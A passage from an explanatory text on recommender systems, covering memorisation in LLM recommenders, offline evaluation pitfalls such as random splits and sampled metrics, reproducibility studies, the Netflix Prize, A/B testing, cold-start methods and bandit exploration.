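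The factors made a large difference in every case, but the first column is a weak baseline. Those models were given each item as a code number, so knowledge about lipstick couldn't help them with "item 4127". A model that reads titles and descriptions would start from a better position. The last column is a stronger baseline, and the combined model beat it on one of the three datasets.

A language model can also pick up collaborative signals during training, without being given factors. Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation*, trained one with 4 billion parameters to predict people's next purchases on Amazon. It relied heavily on pairs of products that had been bought one after the other in the training data. For example, if buyers of football boots often bought socks next, it recommended socks to people with boots. The model did this more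 than a smaller transformer that had never been trained on ordinary text, and more than a copy of itself trained from random starting values. The general knowledge it gained from ordinary text therefore seems to have made it better at memorising shopping sequences.

Memorised pairs help when they include a person's next purchase, but for many people they don't. Kim and colleagues added two training tasks, in which the model had to list the items that often appeared in the same histories as a given item, even several steps apart, and the items with similar descriptions. This raised the share of correct items in its top five by 21% on average. For sports goods, the gain was 50% among people whose next purchase was not a memorised successor and 17% among the others. The improvement came from giving the model more of the co-occurrence information that neighbourhood methods have always used, along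 with some content-based filtering.

### When a simple model is enough

Some of Netflix's reasons for using large models are specific to its business. It recommends films, series, games, live events and podcasts on many different pages, and it has enough members to detect a gain of 0.006%. In a shop with 100,000 purchases a month, the same gain would be six purchases, too few for any experiment to detect.

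A shop with 20,000 products and one main kind of event, such as a purchase, can train EASE in minutes on one machine, and the weights take up less than two gigabytes. The shop can also use these weights to trace a recommendation to an earlier purchase. With a million products, weighted factorisation is the better choice. At 200 factors per product, it stores 200 million numbers for the catalogue, a five-thousandth of what EASE would need, and the work can be split across many machines.

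Recent tests still favour models of this size on ordinary data. Mallea, Nebot and Mugica (2026), in *Alternatives to Shallow Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering*, built a version of EASE that learns weights between users, and another that combines users and items. On a million MovieLens ratings, where there are more users than films, the combined version improved a standard ranking score by 6.3% over EASE. On data about local businesses and check-ins at places, other methods did better, but they also had closed-form solutions and beat every neural network in the comparison. Every variant of EASE finished the experiment within minutes. The networks were several years old and none was a language model, so the result doesn't show how GenRec would do on the same data. But a small service should still try the simple model first, and adopt a larger one only if it beats a well-tuned version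 of the simple one.

A sequence model is a strong choice when order matters, as with episodes, news or a shopping trip in progress, or when many parts of a service could share one representation of each user. A language model is worth considering when items have informative descriptions but few recorded interactions, because text is then the best evidence available.

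## Testing whether recommendations are good

The usual test of a recommender hides part of the record of what people did, trains the model on the rest and checks how well it predicts the hidden part. Researchers call this an *offline* test because it needs no live users. It is cheap, but it shows only how well a model predicts past behaviour, so companies follow it with an A/B test. The whole procedure has four steps:

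1. Split the record by date. The oldest part is for training, a later part (the *validation set*) for choosing settings, and the most recent part (the *test set*) for the final score.
2. Tune every model in the comparison, including the old ones, by training it with many settings and keeping those that do best on the validation set.
3. Score each tuned model once on the test set.
4. Run the winner against the current system in an A/B test.

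If someone tries 100 versions of a recommender on the test set and reports the best score, that score is partly luck. For this reason, Netflix calculated its contest's public leaderboard from only half of the secret ratings.

### Why the split should follow the calendar

Many researchers split the record at random, which lets the model learn from the future. Suppose Ana watched *Alien* in February and its sequel in March. A random split may hide *Alien* and leave the sequel in the training data, which makes it easy to predict that she watched the original. A live system in February would not have the data from March. It would also lack data on which new releases later became hits, which a random sample of the whole year includes. Scores from random splits therefore tend to be too high.

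Hiding each person's last few items, as Netflix did for its contest, still lets the model train on some data from after the choices it has to predict. If Ben left the service in 2019 and other people's histories run to 2024, the model predicts Ben's last choice using five years of later viewing. A single cut-off date for everybody prevents this, but people who did nothing after that date drop out of the test. Hu and colleagues used such a date when they trained on four weeks of television viewing and tested on the fifth.

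Even researchers who specialise in checking other people's results often neglect this. In *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, Said and Bellogín (2026) examined 50 papers published between 2020 and 2025 in a track for such work at RecSys, the recommender systems conference. Of these, 29 did not report how they had split the data, and 11 used random splits, the most common kind reported. Said and Bellogín suggest that people who repeat an experiment tend to copy its set-up, including its faults, so that they can compare their numbers with the published ones.

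### Recall and NDCG

Most offline tests now score the top *k* items of each person's list, leaving out items the person had already chosen before the cut-off date. *Recall at k* is the share of the hidden items that appear there:

recall@k = hidden items in the top k / all hidden items

Some researchers hide one item per person and report the *hit rate*, the share of people whose hidden item is among the top *k* recommendations. With only one hidden item per person, the hit rate equals recall.

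Recall ignores the order within the top *k*. *Normalised discounted cumulative gain*, or NDCG, gives more credit for hits near the top. A hit at position *p* scores 1/log₂(*p* + 1) points, which is 1 at the first position, 0.63 at the second, 0.5 at the third and 0.29 at the tenth. NDCG then divides the total by the highest total possible for that person, so a perfect list scores 1.

Suppose Ana watched three films after the cut-off date, and two models each put two of them in her top five:

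| | Positions of the hits | Recall@5 | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 2 and 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Model Q | 1 and 2 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Model P scores 0.63 + 0.43 = 1.06 and Model Q scores 1.63. The best possible list, with the three films in the first three places, scores 2.13.

The right *k* depends on how many recommendations people look at. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, reported that a typical member lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds, having looked at 10 to 20 titles, so a *k* of 10 or 20 suits a home page. For the retrieval stage, recall at several hundred is more useful because the ranking model will reorder whatever it receives.

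Both measures count a recommended film as a mistake if Ana didn't watch it, even if she would have loved it. The record also skews them, because people mostly respond to what a service has shown them.

### A lower rating error can give a worse list

RMSE, the measure in the Netflix Prize, can disagree with the quality of a list. Suppose Ana would truly rate three films 5, 4 and 2 stars:

| | True rating | Predictions with low error | Predictions with high error |
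|---|---|---|---|
| Film 1 | 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Film 2 | 4 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Film 3 | 2 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| RMSE | | 0.64 | 1.01 |
| First recommendation | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 1 |

The predictions in the last column are all about a star too low, which doesn't change the order of the films. The other set is nearly perfect for two films, but its one large error puts the best film in second place.

RMSE also covers only the films people chose to rate, whereas a recommender has to pick from the whole catalogue. In *Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-n Recommendation Tasks* (2010), Cremonesi, Koren and Turrin pointed out that many commercial systems show people their top recommendations without the predicted ratings. They argued for measuring the list directly, with precision (the share of the top *k* that the person liked) and recall. Koren was a winner of the Netflix Prize, which gave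 the argument some authority.

*HybridSVD* (2018) reports that PureSVD, a very simple method, outperformed other algorithms at ranking. PureSVD fills every empty cell of the rating matrix with a zero and applies ordinary singular value decomposition. The Netflix contestants had good reason to avoid this, since the zeros pull the predictions far below any real rating, which would make the RMSE very high. But only the order of the predictions matters for a ranked list, and the zeros help by supplying the weak evidence of dislike that Hu and colleagues also used.

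Researchers have largely accepted the argument. In the papers Said and Bellogín examined, NDCG and recall were the most common measures, and RMSE was rare.

### Scoring against a small sample

To compute exact recall, the program must score every item in the catalogue for every test user, which is slow when there are millions of items. To save time, many researchers instead ranked each hidden item against about 100 others drawn at random and reported how often it made the top ten.

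Ranking the film a user watched against a small random sample instead of the full catalogue makes the task far too easy. Suppose a catalogue holds 10,000 other films and the model ranks 500 of them above the film Ana watched. Her film is at position 501, and she would never scroll that far. But in a random sample of 100 of the other films, only about 5 would rank above hers, so it would land around sixth place and count as a top-10 hit about 97% of the time.

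Sampling can inflate some models' scores more than others, which can reverse the models' order. Krichene and Rendle's *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)* (2021), a summary of their 2020 paper, showed this by comparing three invented recommenders on five hidden items in a catalogue of 10,000. They repeated the sampled test 1,000 times with 99 random items. NDCG here covers the whole list, without a cut-off.

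| | True positions of the five items | Exact recall@10 | Sampled recall@10 | Exact NDCG | Sampled NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.150 | 0.724 |
| B | 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.122 | 0.444 |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.208 | 0.460 |

Only recommender C puts any hidden item in a top ten of the full list, and it has the best exact scores. Recommender A puts none there, yet it gets perfect recall in the sampled test. Each sampled film represents about 100 films in the catalogue, so the top ten of the sample corresponds roughly to the top 900 of the full list.

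As the sample of items gets smaller, the ranking measures become more alike. In the limit, they all reduce to the share of item pairs ranked in the right order. This measure, which underlies Bayesian personalised ranking, gives no extra weight to the top of the list. Repeating the test with new samples doesn't help, because the error is systematic. On MovieLens data, Krichene and Rendle found that sampled scores would have made the worst of their recommenders look like the best.

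They proposed a correction that estimates the true position first and then applies the measure:

estimated position = 1 + (number of other items) × (sampled position − 1) / (sample size)

For Ana's film, this gives 1 + 10,000 × 5/100 = 501, the right answer. The corrected scores identified the better recommender more often, but they varied more from one sample to the next. They also can't recover information missing from the sample. If a film is truly tenth, there is a 91% chance that a sample of 100 contains none of the nine films above it, and it then looks the same as a film that is truly first. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) accordingly reports that even the best estimates from basic sampling fail when *k* is small. *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020) found that larger samples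 bring the ranking of models closer to the exact ranking, and advises against sampling on small datasets, where it saves little time.

### Simple models against neural networks

Neglect of step 2, tuning every model, exaggerated progress in ranking items much as it had in predicting MovieLens ratings.

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach searched four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 for papers that proposed a neural network for ranking items, and found 18. They counted a paper as reproducible if its code worked with minimal changes and at least one of its datasets was available, along with enough information to recreate the split between training and test data. If something was missing, they wrote to the paper's authors and waited 30 days. Only 7 of the 18 papers met these criteria.

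They then reran each experiment with its original data, measures and settings, and added simple methods for comparison: a popularity list, the user-based and item-based neighbourhood methods, and two methods based on random walks. A random walk goes from Ana to a film she watched, then to another viewer of that film, then to another film that person watched. Films where the walk often ends rank highest. An automatic search tried 35 combinations of settings for each method, such as the number of neighbours and the strength of the correction for small overlaps.

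Six of the seven networks often lost to these simple methods. The seventh clearly beat them, but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. The first case they describe is a network called Collaborative Memory Networks, whose inventors had reported that it outperformed every rival. The table shows the share of people whose hidden item made the top five:

| | Scientific articles (CiteULike) | Images (Pinterest) | Product reviews (Epinions) |
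|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 18.0% | 16.7% | 54.3% |
| Similar users | 82.1% | 68.9% | 35.1% |
| Similar items | 81.2% | 69.7% | 38.2% |
| Random walk, adjusted for popularity | 82.3% | 70.2% | 35.1% |
| Collaborative Memory Networks | 80.7% | 68.7% | 42.0% |

On Epinions, the network beat every other personalised method, but a list of the most popular items, which its inventors had not tried, did better still. Activity in that dataset is concentrated on a few items, and the network recommended items 8 to 25% more popular than those from the neighbourhood and random-walk methods. It may have done well there simply by favouring popular items.

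The hit rates are so high because the network's inventors used only a small random sample of items in their test, as Krichene and Rendle note, and Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues kept that protocol. The table therefore shows that the network loses its lead even under its inventors' own test, but the table is a poor guide to which method would make the best list from the full catalogue.

In a larger, later study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2021), Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues searched six conferences, found 26 relevant papers and could reproduce 12. Simple methods such as nearest neighbours beat 8 of the 12 networks. When the researchers added to the comparison established models that learn from data, including EASE and matrix factorisation, only one network was clearly better than the older methods, and only on one dataset.

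They trace this partly to the freedom researchers have in choosing datasets, measures and competitors. If researchers compare a new network only with earlier networks, which were themselves tested against poorly tuned methods, each paper can report progress even if the line of work as a whole makes none. The study's findings don't cover the 14 papers whose experiments the team could not rerun, and they come from academic datasets, which are tiny compared with a large company's.

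Automatic tuning can also make an old method look worse than it is. Rendle and colleagues tuned weighted matrix factorisation by hand and brought it level with newer methods on four benchmarks where several groups, including one studying reproducibility, had found that it did badly. It beat every other method on at least half of the comparisons. Rendle and colleagues advise against searching all the settings at once. They suggest starting with about 128 factors, finding roughly good values for the other settings, and then refining those values while doubling the number of factors until the results stop improving. On 20 million MovieLens ratings, 2,000 factors worked best, even though the average user had only 73 ratings. An automatic search with 50 attempts, like the one in the 2021 study, could easily miss such a combination, so the older methods may be stronger than even that study suggests.

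Attempts to reproduce published experiments have become more common. RecSys accepted two papers in its reproducibility track in 2020 and 22 in 2025, although the conference also broadened the track's scope, and many of the newer papers offer datasets or software. Said and Bellogín found 186 algorithms in the 50 papers, but only six appeared ten times or more, and most of the experiments used ratings from MovieLens, Amazon or the music site Last.fm. Researchers who repeated a single earlier study usually added competing algorithms and evaluation measures but kept the same data. This work has made published experiments easier to verify, but a method that performs best on these datasets may not do so on news or job advertisements.

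### The case for newer models

The networks in those studies date from 2018 or earlier, and some researchers defend newer designs. Many of these are *graph neural networks*, which treat the rating matrix as a web of links between users and the items they chose. The model repeatedly mixes each user's factors with those of linked items, and each item's factors with those of linked users, so after a few rounds Ana's factors reflect people several links away.

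Malitesta, Mancino and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Graph Neural Networks in Recommender Systems*, write that graph neural networks often outperform other collaborative filtering methods, including latent factor models. They acknowledge that comparisons with carefully tuned rivals have exposed weaknesses that the original papers did not mention. They mainly argue that how well these models compare depends on the data. They draw many small datasets from larger ones and measure properties such as the number of links per user and how far users' choices overlap. They then train several models on each dataset and work out statistically which properties go with good results. If they are right, a single ranking is the wrong way to choose a model, and a service should run the comparison on its own records.

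*TailSpec-EASE* (Shen, 2026) extended an EASE-like linear model with facts about the items, such as a book's author or genre, and gave these facts more weight for items with few interactions. Shen compared this model with LightGCN, a graph network, and KGAT, a graph network that also uses such facts, ranking every unseen item for each user. The models had similar accuracy but needed very different amounts of computation.

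On Amazon's book data, the linear model had the best NDCG and trained in 37 seconds on a laptop. KGAT took 2,584 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, and LightGCN took 15,800 seconds without one. KGAT was nearly level with the linear model on music and better on local businesses. The linear model found more of the rarely chosen items on all four datasets.

However, Shen tuned the linear and classical models but left the two graph networks at their original settings. This is the reverse of the old fault, in which the simpler models went untuned, and KGAT might have done better if it had been tuned too. The gap in training time is harder to dismiss, because tuning the graph networks would only have widened it.

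For language models, the evidence from public data is thinner. In the experiments by Hossain and colleagues, a language model with collaborative factors beat the best conventional recommender on one of three datasets. Supporters of these models can fairly reply that small public datasets don't test the models' main advantages, which are using text about the items, handling many tasks with one model and training on a very large scale. Evidence for those advantages has to come from inside companies, as with GenRec's small but measurable gain in Netflix's live test.

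### What Netflix did with the prize-winning entry

The Netflix Prize is the best-known example of the gap between a test score and a working service. Netflix never put the million-dollar algorithm into production (FlowingData, 2012). In a company blog post, *Netflix Recommendations*, Amatriain and Basilico (2012) explained that Netflix had tested some of the new methods offline, and the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort" of bringing them into the live system.

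Netflix did use some of the contest's results, however. *Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013) explains that the company picked out the two best-performing algorithms from the source code of the 2007 progress-prize entry, which its team had spent more than 2,000 hours on. Matrix factorisation had an RMSE of 0.8914, and a *restricted Boltzmann machine*, a simple neural network that learns patterns in which films people rate and how they rate them, had an RMSE of 0.8990. A blend of the two scored 0.88.

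Two algorithms therefore delivered about three quarters of the improvement over Cinematch that the winners reached with hundreds. Netflix had to rework both before using them, because the contestants had built them for 100 million ratings, while Netflix had more than 5 billion, and the algorithms could not adapt as members added new ratings. Netflix was still using both in 2013.

The other reason was that the company's problem had changed. By the time the contest ended, streaming had given Netflix viewing records to learn from as well as star ratings. Amatriain describes how its engineers began to combine a film's predicted rating with its popularity, using a program that learned from past choices how much weight to give each. Adding more inputs improved the ranking a great deal. By 2015, according to Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, the predicted star rating was one of several facts the service could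 display beside a title, along with awards and cast.

Amatriain also warns about testing one change at a time. A new kind of data may not seem to help if the current model is too simple to learn from it, and a more powerful model may not seem to help without richer data. An offline comparison can therefore lead a company to reject two changes that would have worked well together.

### What a live test measures

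An A/B test assigns users to groups at random, so any lasting difference between the groups, beyond chance, comes from the recommendation system. In an offline test, a model scores well for predicting that a viewer will watch the next episode of a series, even if she would have watched it anyway. In an A/B test, a model scores better only if its recommendations change what people do.

Netflix subscribers pay a monthly fee, so the company most wanted to know whether they stayed. In 2015, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt reported that its engineers tried out ideas offline using past viewing data, then ran A/B tests focused on keeping members and on medium-term engagement, such as hours watched. They said that years of work on personalisation had reduced monthly cancellations by several percentage points, though this is the company's own estimate of its product's value. They also said that recommendations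 influenced about 80% of the hours people streamed, which doesn't mean that people would have watched 80% less without them.

A recommender's effect on cancellations is hard to measure because cancellations are rare. Netflix's monthly rate was in the low single digits, and much of it came from failed payments, which no recommender can prevent. Suppose 2% of members leave each month and a better system would cut this to 1.9%. A company would need about 300,000 members in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Smaller services have to measure something more frequent, such as clicks, purchases or hours watched, though a rise in these may not mean that customers are happier or will stay longer.

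## New users and new items

Collaborative filtering has no data on a new user or item until interactions are recorded. This is called the *cold-start* problem. It occurs when a new user joins a busy service, a new item enters an established catalogue, or the whole service is new. It can hurt a business because a new user who sees a dull first screen may not return, and a new film that nobody watches can't collect the views that would get it recommended.

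### What breaks in each case

Suppose Gus joins the service whose film ratings are in the small table. Before he rates anything, an item-based method has no ratings of his to weight, and a user-based method finds no films that he and Ana have both rated, so their correlation is zero divided by zero. If he then rates one film that Ana has rated, the correlation is still undefined, because his mean over the shared films equals his only rating and his deviation is zero. In matrix factorisation, no training error involves Gus's factors until he rates something, so the penalty drives them all to zero. His predictions are then the overall mean plus each film's bias, so he gets the same list as every other newcomer.

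Models fail on a new film in the same ways, but with worse results. A model trained on star ratings predicts an average score for it. A model trained on views treats each empty cell as weak evidence of dislike, and a new film has only empty cells. Weighted factorisation and EASE both give it a score of exactly 0 for every user, which is too low for any top ten.

A new service faces both problems and has no popularity list, so it must rely on item descriptions, its editors' choices and whatever it can learn from outside. *Getting to Know You* (Rashid, Albert and colleagues, 2002) describes one early remedy, *filterbots*, programs that rate every item by analysing its content. The first human users then have some ratings to agree or disagree with.

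New items are far more common than tests with random splits suggest. Dong, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Retrieval Bottlenecks in LLM-Based Cold-Start Recommendation*, split five public datasets by date. In the last part, 32% of restaurant choices, 64% of film choices and 91% of news choices were items with no earlier interactions. A random split hides this because it puts some of each item's later interactions into the training data.

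### Popular items and cautious averages

Recommendation engines usually fall back on showing an unknown visitor a list of popular items, perhaps for the visitor's country or language. Rashid and colleagues advised shops to show the most popular items rather than the highest-rated ones. A list of the highest averages would fill up with items that only one enthusiast has rated.

*Shrinkage* reduces that problem. Koren and Bell corrected film averages this way, by adding a penalty to the number of ratings in the divisor. With a mean of 3 and a penalty of 5, one 5-star rating raises a film's estimate to 3 + 2/6, or 3.33. Five such ratings raise it to 4.00, and fifty to 4.82.

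Shrinkage takes almost no computation, but it holds back good new films as well as bad ones. A film with an estimate of 3.33 won't displace an established favourite, so few people see it and its estimate hardly moves. The popularity list, for its part, ignores the little data the service has about a new user. Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, tested methods on people with at most ten recorded interactions. The random-walk method that did well in Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues' comparison had an NDCG three times that of the popularity list for books, and more than four times for music. A service should therefore switch to personal recommendations after a user's first few actions.

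### Questions for newcomers

A service can get those first few actions by asking for them, as Ringo did with its list of 125 artists, but most questions waste the newcomer's time. If everybody likes a film, the service learns little about Gus from finding out that he likes it too, and if hardly anybody has seen it, he probably can't answer.

Rashid and colleagues measured how much an answer reveals by its *entropy*, in bits:

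entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of a film's raters who gave each number of stars. If 90% gave 5 stars and 10% gave 4, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If half gave 5 stars and half gave 1, it is 1 bit. But newcomers can only rate films they have seen, so the expected yield of a question is the entropy multiplied by the chance of an answer. If 60% of people have seen the first film and 2% the second, the yields are 0.28 and 0.02 bits, so it is better to ask about the first film.

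Choosing films by entropy alone made the questionnaire unusable, because entropy favours obscure films, including those with just two ratings, a 1 and a 5. In a pilot study, two people each had to look through several hundred films before they found ten they could rate.

The researchers then simulated the sign-up process for 7,335 MovieLens users who had each rated at least 200 films. They hid each person's ratings, "asked" about 30 to 90 films and predicted the remaining ratings from the answers. Popularity multiplied by entropy gave the smallest errors, with popularity alone close behind. A personalised method, which asked about films that often went together with those the newcomer had already rated, got by far the most answers, but its 57 ratings gave predictions about as inaccurate as those from eight ratings of randomly chosen films. Rashid and colleagues suggest that the method asked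 someone who had seen one *Star Trek* film about all the others, when the first answer would have been enough to predict the rest.

In the live test, 351 people joined MovieLens over ten days. The site showed them pages of ten films until they had rated at least ten.

| How the site chose the films | Average pages needed | People who gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular first | 1.9 | 10 of 91 |
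| Personalised from the second page | 2.3 | 10 of 92 |
| Entropy × logarithm of popularity | 4.0 | 13 of 92 |
| The site's old method, mostly random | 7.0 | 16 of 76 |

The page averages leave out the people who gave up. People in the last group had declined to take part in the experiment, so they may have been less patient to begin with. The differences in drop-outs among the other three groups are small enough to be due to chance. The saving in effort is clear, though, and popular films are a sound choice for most of the questions. About one newcomer in nine left even with the quickest questionnaires. Questions about popular films also bring those films even more ratings, so Rashid and colleagues recommended mixing in a few random films.

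### Placing a new user without retraining

Once Gus has rated something, a factor model can work out his factors at once. The program keeps the film factors fixed and solves for his alone, which is one half-step of alternating least squares. Engineers call this *folding in*. With one factor, the formula is:

user's factor = Σ (film's factor × rating's deviation from the mean) / (Σ film's factor² + penalty)

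Suppose the penalty is 1, and Gus rates films whose factor is 1 at two stars above the mean. His factor is 2/(1 + 1) = 1 after one rating, 4/3 ≈ 1.33 after two, and about 1.82 after ten, and it approaches 2 as he rates more. As in the shrunken average, the penalty lets early ratings move his factor only part of the way to 2.

With 200 factors the program solves 200 equations, which still takes well under a second. After a single rating, the solution is always a scaled copy of the film's own factors. If Gus has rated only *Alien*, and liked it, the model treats him as having exactly the taste that *Alien* represents. Rating a second film with nearly the same factors changes the size of his factors but hardly their proportions. This fits the *Star Trek* result and is a good reason to ask newcomers about films of different kinds.

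Folding in can also produce too strong a prediction from a new user's ratings. In the earlier one-factor example for the small table, *Alien* had the number 1.33 and *Casablanca* −1.67. Gus's 5 stars for *Alien* would give him a factor of 0.96, and the model would predict 1.4 stars for *Casablanca*, because its single factor puts the two films at opposite ends, so that anyone who loves one is predicted to dislike the other.

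Folding in takes very little computation, but Gus's history doesn't affect the film factors until the next full training run. If many newcomers differ from the existing audience, as when a service opens in another country, the old film factors may describe their tastes badly. EASE and two-tower models don't need folding in, because they compute a user's scores directly from that user's history.

With no ratings, the formula gives Gus a factor of zero. A service that knows something else about him can give him a better starting factor. *Bridging the Semantic-Collaborative Gap* (Truong, Trenkle and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tubi, a free, ad-supported streaming service, does this. Tubi groups established devices by user details such as age and gender, averages the learned factors in each group, and gives every new device its group's average. In a live A/B test, viewing time rose by 0.39%,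 the number of days with a worthwhile amount of viewing by 0.29%, and the share of visits that led quickly to five minutes of viewing by 0.43%. The paper gives no margins of error. The method requires personal details that some people won't provide, and it starts everyone in a group with the same recommendations.

### Predicting a new item's factors

Folding in works for items too, once a few people have responded to them. Before that, the service has only a description of the item. A common approach is to train a neural network on older items to predict their known factors from their text, pictures or sound. The service then runs the network on the new item and uses the predicted factors to score it for every user in the usual way.

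A description contains only part of what makes people choose something. Two songs can sound much alike, for example, and have quite different audiences. Tamm, Meehan and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Artist Catalogs for Cold-Start Music Recommendation*, point out that most new tracks come from artists whose earlier tracks already have listeners. A service can start a new track with the average factors of the artist's other tracks.

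The same idea works with directors. Ridley Scott made both *Alien* and *Blade Runner*, whose numbers in the one-factor example were 1.33 and 1.67, so a new film of his would start at their average, 1.5, and the model would recommend it to Ana. That would be a poor guess for *Thelma & Louise*, so the description still matters, because it can show which of the earlier works the new one resembles.

Tamm and colleagues tested both kinds of information on two listening datasets. Adding the artist's average to existing methods that used only the sound often doubled or tripled their accuracy. Their model, ACARec, compares the new track with each of the artist's earlier ones and learns how much weight to give each. The table shows recall at 20 on the larger dataset, Yambda, for all new tracks and for those by artists the listener had never played.

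| | All new tracks | Artists new to the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the artist's factors | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| The same, weighted towards similar-sounding tracks | 9.8% | 5.4% |
| Network using the sound and the artist's average | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| ACARec | 18.4% | 12.6% |

On the smaller dataset, which had only 1,474 new tracks to choose from, the plain average reached 35.4% and ACARec 37.3%, so a small service could reasonably use the plain average. A large service can limit ACARec's extra computation by using only each artist's 20 most popular tracks, which was nearly as accurate as using all of them.

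None of these methods help with brand-new artists, who accounted for 15% of listening to new tracks on Yambda and 6.5% on the other dataset. The researchers left these artists out of their tests, which also ranked new tracks only against one another, so the results don't show how a service should mix new tracks with familiar music.

Tubi has to recommend new films and series before they have an audience. Its model uses a graph network to compute a device's factors from what people have watched on it, but computes a title's factors only from its description, including its genre, cast and script. Because the model doesn't learn separate factors for each title, it can't memorise which old titles were hits. It has to learn which features of a description go with which audience, and this applies equally to a title that arrived today. Tubi then finds the established titles closest to the new one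 and uses their audiences as a stand-in for the new title's.

In its first live test, this model replaced one that compared titles by the meaning of their descriptions. Total viewing time rose by 0.10%, and new titles were promoted 13% faster. Three further rounds of changes gave gains of 0.16%, 0.42% and 0.17%. The largest gain came from a round that filled gaps in the descriptions, so most of the work in this remedy is probably keeping good records about the catalogue.

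### Item codes built from content

Some recent recommenders generate the name of the next item piece by piece, as a language model generates words. Whether such a system can recommend a new item depends on how items are named. If the names are arbitrary numbers, the model will never produce a number it didn't see in training. Using titles as names lets the model draw on what it learned about language, but different titles share many words and are easy to confuse.

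A *semantic ID* is a short series of codes that software generates from an item's description. The first code marks a broad group, and later ones make finer distinctions. *Alien* might be 17-203-88, and a new film about a monster on a spaceship 17-203-5. The hope is that a model that has learned to predict 17 and then 203 for fans of *Alien* will also recommend the new film.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Reproducibility Study of Cold-Start Recommendation in Generative Recommenders*, using data on toys, short videos and computer games. They withheld all of some users' records from training, then gave the models between one and ten past choices for each of these new users. The table gives recall at 10 for games on the Steam platform.

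| | Known users and games | New users | Unseen games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, a transformer without text | 7.6% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Random numbers as names | 4.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Titles as names | 4.8% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| Semantic IDs (OneRec) | 8.3% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

OneRec lost about a quarter of its accuracy on new users and more than nine tenths on unseen games. Using titles worked best for unseen games but was far behind on everything else.

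Zhang and colleagues traced the failure of semantic IDs on new items to the way the model generates them. At each step, the model can use only codes that lead to an existing item. There are 256 possible codes for the first position, but an average of only 35 remain for the second and 1.3 for the third. This narrowing helps with known items. A model called TIGER predicted the first code correctly 10% of the time and the third 82% of the time. For unseen items, the figures were 7% and 3%. The model tends to follow a sequence of codes that was common in its training data, after which it can no longer reach the new item.

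Reducing the codes from 256 to 32 per position left more choices open at the later steps. On the toys dataset, recall for unseen items doubled from 0.34% to 0.68%, while recall for known items fell from 6.5% to 6.0%. The dataset contained only 48 unseen items, so the exact size of the gain means little, but the trade-off follows from the design. Larger language models improved the results only slightly. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards good recommendations, made no consistent difference.

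### Exploration

A service can't confirm even a good guess about a new item until people see the item. *Exploration* means showing items partly to learn about them. The simplest method shows a randomly chosen item on a fixed share of visits, say 5%, and the item with the best record on the rest. If random items get clicks on 2% of showings and the best one on 5%, the service loses 3% of the clicks it would get by always showing the best item. Much of that loss yields no useful information, because the method keeps testing items that have already done badly.

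The *upper-confidence-bound* rule directs the effort to items with little evidence. It shows the item with the highest score:

score = average clicks per showing + √(2 ln(t) / n)

Here t is the number of showings of all items so far, and n is the number for this item. Suppose t is 1,002. A new item with one click in 2 showings scores 0.50 + 2.63 = 3.13. An old item with 300 clicks in 1,000 showings scores 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.42, so the rule shows the new item. The new item's score is higher than any possible click rate because two showings provide little evidence, which makes the bonus large. If nobody clicked on the new item again, the rule would show it about 80 more times and then return to the old one. While an item isn't being shown, its bonus grows slowly with the logarithm of t, so the rule eventually tries it again.

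With little data on a new item, shrinkage lowers its score because it might be worse than it looks, while exploration raises its score because it might be better. Exploration makes the current list worse to improve later ones, so shrinkage suits a list that has to be good today.

This simple rule treats all visitors alike, which is a poor fit for news, where many readers are also new. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), Li, Chu and colleagues adapted it for Yahoo's front page. ("Bandit" algorithms are named after slot machines, where a gambler faces the same choice between a familiar machine and an untried one.) Their method, LinUCB, described each visitor by how closely they matched five groups of readers. For each article, it learned how strongly each group responded, using the folding-in calculation with a penalty of 1 and the roles of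 user and item exchanged. The same calculation gives the bonus, which is large when few similar readers have seen the article, so an article that thousands of teenagers have seen can still be worth testing on pensioners.

The researchers tested the method on a share of Yahoo's visits in May 2009 in which the site had picked the main story at random from a pool chosen by its editors. They tuned each algorithm on 4.7 million of these visits from one day and compared the algorithms on about 36 million from a later week. The test replayed the visits one by one. It counted a visit and its outcome, click or no click, only if the algorithm chose the story that the visitor had seen. Because the original choices were random, the counted visits were a fair sample. With 20 stories in the pool, about one visit in 20 would count.

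LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored who the visitor was, and its lead grew when data were scarcer. This is strong evidence that visitor information speeds up learning, but it came from replaying recorded visits, which can't show whether readers who see more experimental stories come back less often. Showing visitors random stories also did some harm, though not much, because editors had vetted every story. A site that accepts uploads from anyone doesn't have that protection.

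### How far language models help

A language model has knowledge from outside the service, which can supplement a newcomer's short record. Di Palma and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both old models by now, only a list of things a person liked and asked for 50 recommendations. Because this method needs no other users' records, a new service could use it on its first day. The table gives NDCG at 10 for people with no more than ten interactions.

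| | Books | Music | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 0.012 | 0.053 | 0.025 |
| Random walk, adjusted for popularity | 0.035 | 0.239 | 0.079 |
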